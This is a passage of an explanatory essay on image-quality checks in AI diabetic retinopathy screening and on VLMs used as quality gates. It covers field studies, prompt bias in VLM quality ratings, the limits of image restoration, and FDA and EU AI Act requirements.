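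Disease was also more common among patients without a result (23%) than among those with one (16%), so a clinic can't assume that rejection is unrelated to disease. Studies that leave these patients out will overstate how well screening works. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites an earlier review in which nearly 31 studies excluded ungradable images from their results.

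The image check in the German study does not seem to have been unusually strict. An ophthalmologist who looked only at the photographs considered 71% of patients' images analysable, while IDx-DR analysed 67%. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of screening in practice, describes a study with a much larger gap, in which the AI judged 36% of images ungradable and the ophthalmologist 16%.

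Rejecting poor images can delay care when a clinic has no good alternative, as happened in Thailand, which had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that were using a Google system. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Staff told those patients to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, which frustrated the nurses, especially when they saw no disease in the rejected picture.

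*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that the research team responded by having eye specialists review rejected images alongside the patients' records before anyone had to travel. This makes a rejection less burdensome without lowering the standard for images.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a later, larger Thai study of Google's system, with 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The system detected 91% of sight-threatening disease, compared with 85% for the specialists who checked its readings, with almost the same rate of false alarms. The study referred 31.5% of patients, but this figure combines referrals for disease, ungradable images and poor eyesight, so it does not show whether the system rejected images less often than before.

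An image-quality check can also be too lenient, which is harder to notice because no patient or nurse complains. Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, tested a system at a health centre in Punjab, India. Human graders called an image gradable if at least 80% of the retina was visible, with a clear view of the blood vessels up to their third branching. They judged 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, 21 of them with cataracts, but the system flagged only four of those 50.

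Duggal and colleagues call the system's 100% sensitivity for gradable images excellent, but a gate that accepted every image would also reach 100%. They also report a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.69 for image quality, but the counts above give a kappa of only about 0.14.

Their follow-up also shows that a referral does not always lead to an examination. Of 64 patients whom the centre referred to an eye doctor, the researchers could reach 28 by phone, and only nine of them had gone. The most common reason for not going was the harvest.

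Repeating the photograph at a later visit doesn't always help either. In an older study, *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland*, 3,567 people had ungradable images at their first screening. At the next one, 62% had no retinopathy, 10% had some, and 28% still had ungradable images. A patient whose cataract blocks the view needs a different examination.

### Can a VLM act as the gate?

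Current open VLMs judge medical image quality poorly. *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer, 2026) tested 16 of them, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, by having them rate images from 1 to 5. The images came from MediMeta-C, a benchmark by Imam and colleagues, and included X-rays, mammograms, and images of retinas and blood cells. Each appeared clean and with seven kinds of corruption at five severity levels.

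Pixelation lowered the average rating most, by 21%, from about 3.3 to 2.6. Changes in brightness lowered it by less than 1%. Such a small drop may be reasonable, since a brighter scan can keep all its detail, but the study has no clinicians' ratings to compare it with. Some ratings moved in the wrong direction. InternVL3.5-14B rated one set of mammograms 31% higher with random black and white pixels scattered over them. Ouaari and colleagues suggest that the models may mistake such specks for clinical features. Calcium deposits, which can be a sign of breast cancer, also look like small bright specks.

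The same threshold would not work across models. On clean images, the average rating ranged from 1.5 for LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B to 4.0 for MedGemma-27B. A hospital that required a rating of at least 3 would reject the typical clean image if it used LLaVA but accept it if it used MedGemma.

Irrelevant text in the prompt also changed the models' ratings. When the prompt claimed that a clean image came from a world-class institution, the average rating rose by 17%. When it mentioned an old device, the rating fell by 15%, and by 38% for the two MedGemma models. The added statements raised InternVL3.5-8B's ratings of one set of mammograms by an average of 96%. The images were unchanged, so the ratings should have been too, even though old equipment tends to produce worse images. A hospital that uses a VLM as a gate should therefore keep such details out of the prompt.

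Larger proprietary models may do better, at least when the difference in image quality is obvious. *Can MLLMs Perceive and Describe Medical Image Quality Beyond Scores?* (2025) had models compare the quality of two images. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4o, Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It scored 1.87 for judging coarse differences correctly and 1.48 for fine ones, apparently out of 2.

The models' internal vectors may carry more information about image faults than the ratings in the study by Ouaari and colleagues show. The researchers also measured how far each corruption moved the average of those vectors. Pixelation moved it by 49 units and brightness by 6, in line with the ratings. A small classifier could use the vectors to detect image faults without relying on the ratings, which can shift when the hospital is mentioned.

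### Telling a bad input from a hard question

*Answer, Clarify, or Abstain* (2026) builds such a classifier. It tests four medical VLMs on chest X-rays, CT scans and retinal photographs in cases where the image is corrupted, the question is corrupted, or the image does not match the text. The models' performance fell sharply, and entropy-based uncertainty scores were only weakly related to whether an answer was right. An image-quality gate could catch only the corrupted images, since a sharp scan of the wrong patient would pass.

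The proposed system answers if the case looks reliable, asks for clarification if the input is corrupted, and abstains if the input is sound but the answer remains uncertain. A technician can then repeat a corrupted scan, and an uncertain diagnosis goes to a clinician.

The decision relies on a "reliability layer", a small neural network that takes the VLM's hidden states as input in a single pass and leaves the VLM unchanged. It adapts to new data with fewer than 500 labelled examples. Its AUROC was up to 6 to 8 points higher than the entropy scores achieved, including semantic entropy. If an entropy score had an AUROC of 0.62, the reliability layer would reach about 0.70 at best, which would still leave many errors. AUROC also doesn't measure how often the system picks the right response from the three, which a hospital would need to know before letting it order repeat scans.

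If a VLM asked for clarification, much ordinary software would discard the request. In the clinical test by Fazla and colleagues, the software could not extract an answer from 7.9% of Qwen2.5-VL-72B's replies. When the researchers read such replies from all the models, they found refusals and reports of mismatched images, ambiguous questions and poor image quality. Some of these replies may have contained warnings that a clinician needed.

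### Does repairing the image recover evidence?

Some repairs, such as turning a sideways photograph upright or brightening a dim one, can make information still in the file easier for the model to read.

Software that claims to restore lost detail is different. Let *Y* be the true dose, *X* the blurred photograph and *X̂* the restored version, which the software computes from *X* alone. Information theory then guarantees that

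$$I(Y;\hat X)\le I(Y;X)$$

where *I* is the information that a picture carries about the dose. The restored picture can't contain more evidence about this particular box than the blurred one did. Any extra detail comes from the images on which the developer trained the software, much as a VLM's language prior comes from its training text.

Suppose a blurred digit has a 0.7 probability of being the 2 in "200 mg" and a 0.3 probability of being the 1 in "100 mg". Repair software that minimises the average squared error produces a grey blend of the two digits, which at least looks doubtful. Software that has to produce a realistic picture must choose one. If it always draws the likelier digit, it shows a crisp "200" every time and is wrong for 30% of such photographs. The VLM then reads a clear digit, so its confidence will probably be high, and a quality gate placed after the repair will accept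 the picture.

The image check should therefore score the original photograph, before any restoration. A developer could also have the software generate several restorations with some randomness and check whether the dose differs between them, which would reveal ambiguity that a single restoration can hide. The Detroit police settlement addresses the same risk by requiring reports to show the original picture next to any enhanced version.

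Combining several pictures is safer because each one adds evidence. Averaging four aligned frames with independent noise halves the noise, and a second photograph from another angle may avoid the glare.

Little field evidence exists on restoring degraded images in safety-critical use. MIT Technology Review reports that nurses in Thailand sometimes wasted time trying to edit images that Google's system had rejected. A proper test would blur clear photographs of labels whose text is known, restore them, and count how many unreadable digits were restored correctly and how many were turned into the wrong digit.

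### What regulators ask for

After its decision on IDx-DR, the FDA issued a classification rule for retinal diagnostic software that requires the labelling to explain how to obtain good images and to warn of factors that affect their quality. The agency authorised IDx-DR only for adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Abràmoff and colleagues had discussed the trial's accuracy targets with the agency, which were more than 85% sensitivity and more than 82.5% specificity. Those targets covered only patients with a result, so a system could have met them by rejecting every difficult image. To prevent this, the trial also set a target for the share of patients who got a result. A handheld successor keeps essentially the same image-quality check, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*.

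The EU AI Act covers more products but is less specific. The instructions for a system it classes as high-risk must state the system's expected accuracy and robustness, the known circumstances that may reduce them and, where appropriate, what input data the system needs. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those from its surroundings. An organisation that uses the system and controls its input must ensure the input is relevant and sufficiently representative.

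None of these duties applied yet in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards detailing them were late. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The later date applies to medical devices. The European Commission may limit particular duties where product law already gives equivalent protection, so a maker of retinal-screening software may end up following device law on some points.

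The regulation also narrows what counts as a safety component. AI that only assists users or checks non-safety aspects of quality in a factory does not count as one. A general app that describes photographs for blind people probably falls outside the high-risk rules too, even if some users rely on it to read medicine labels.
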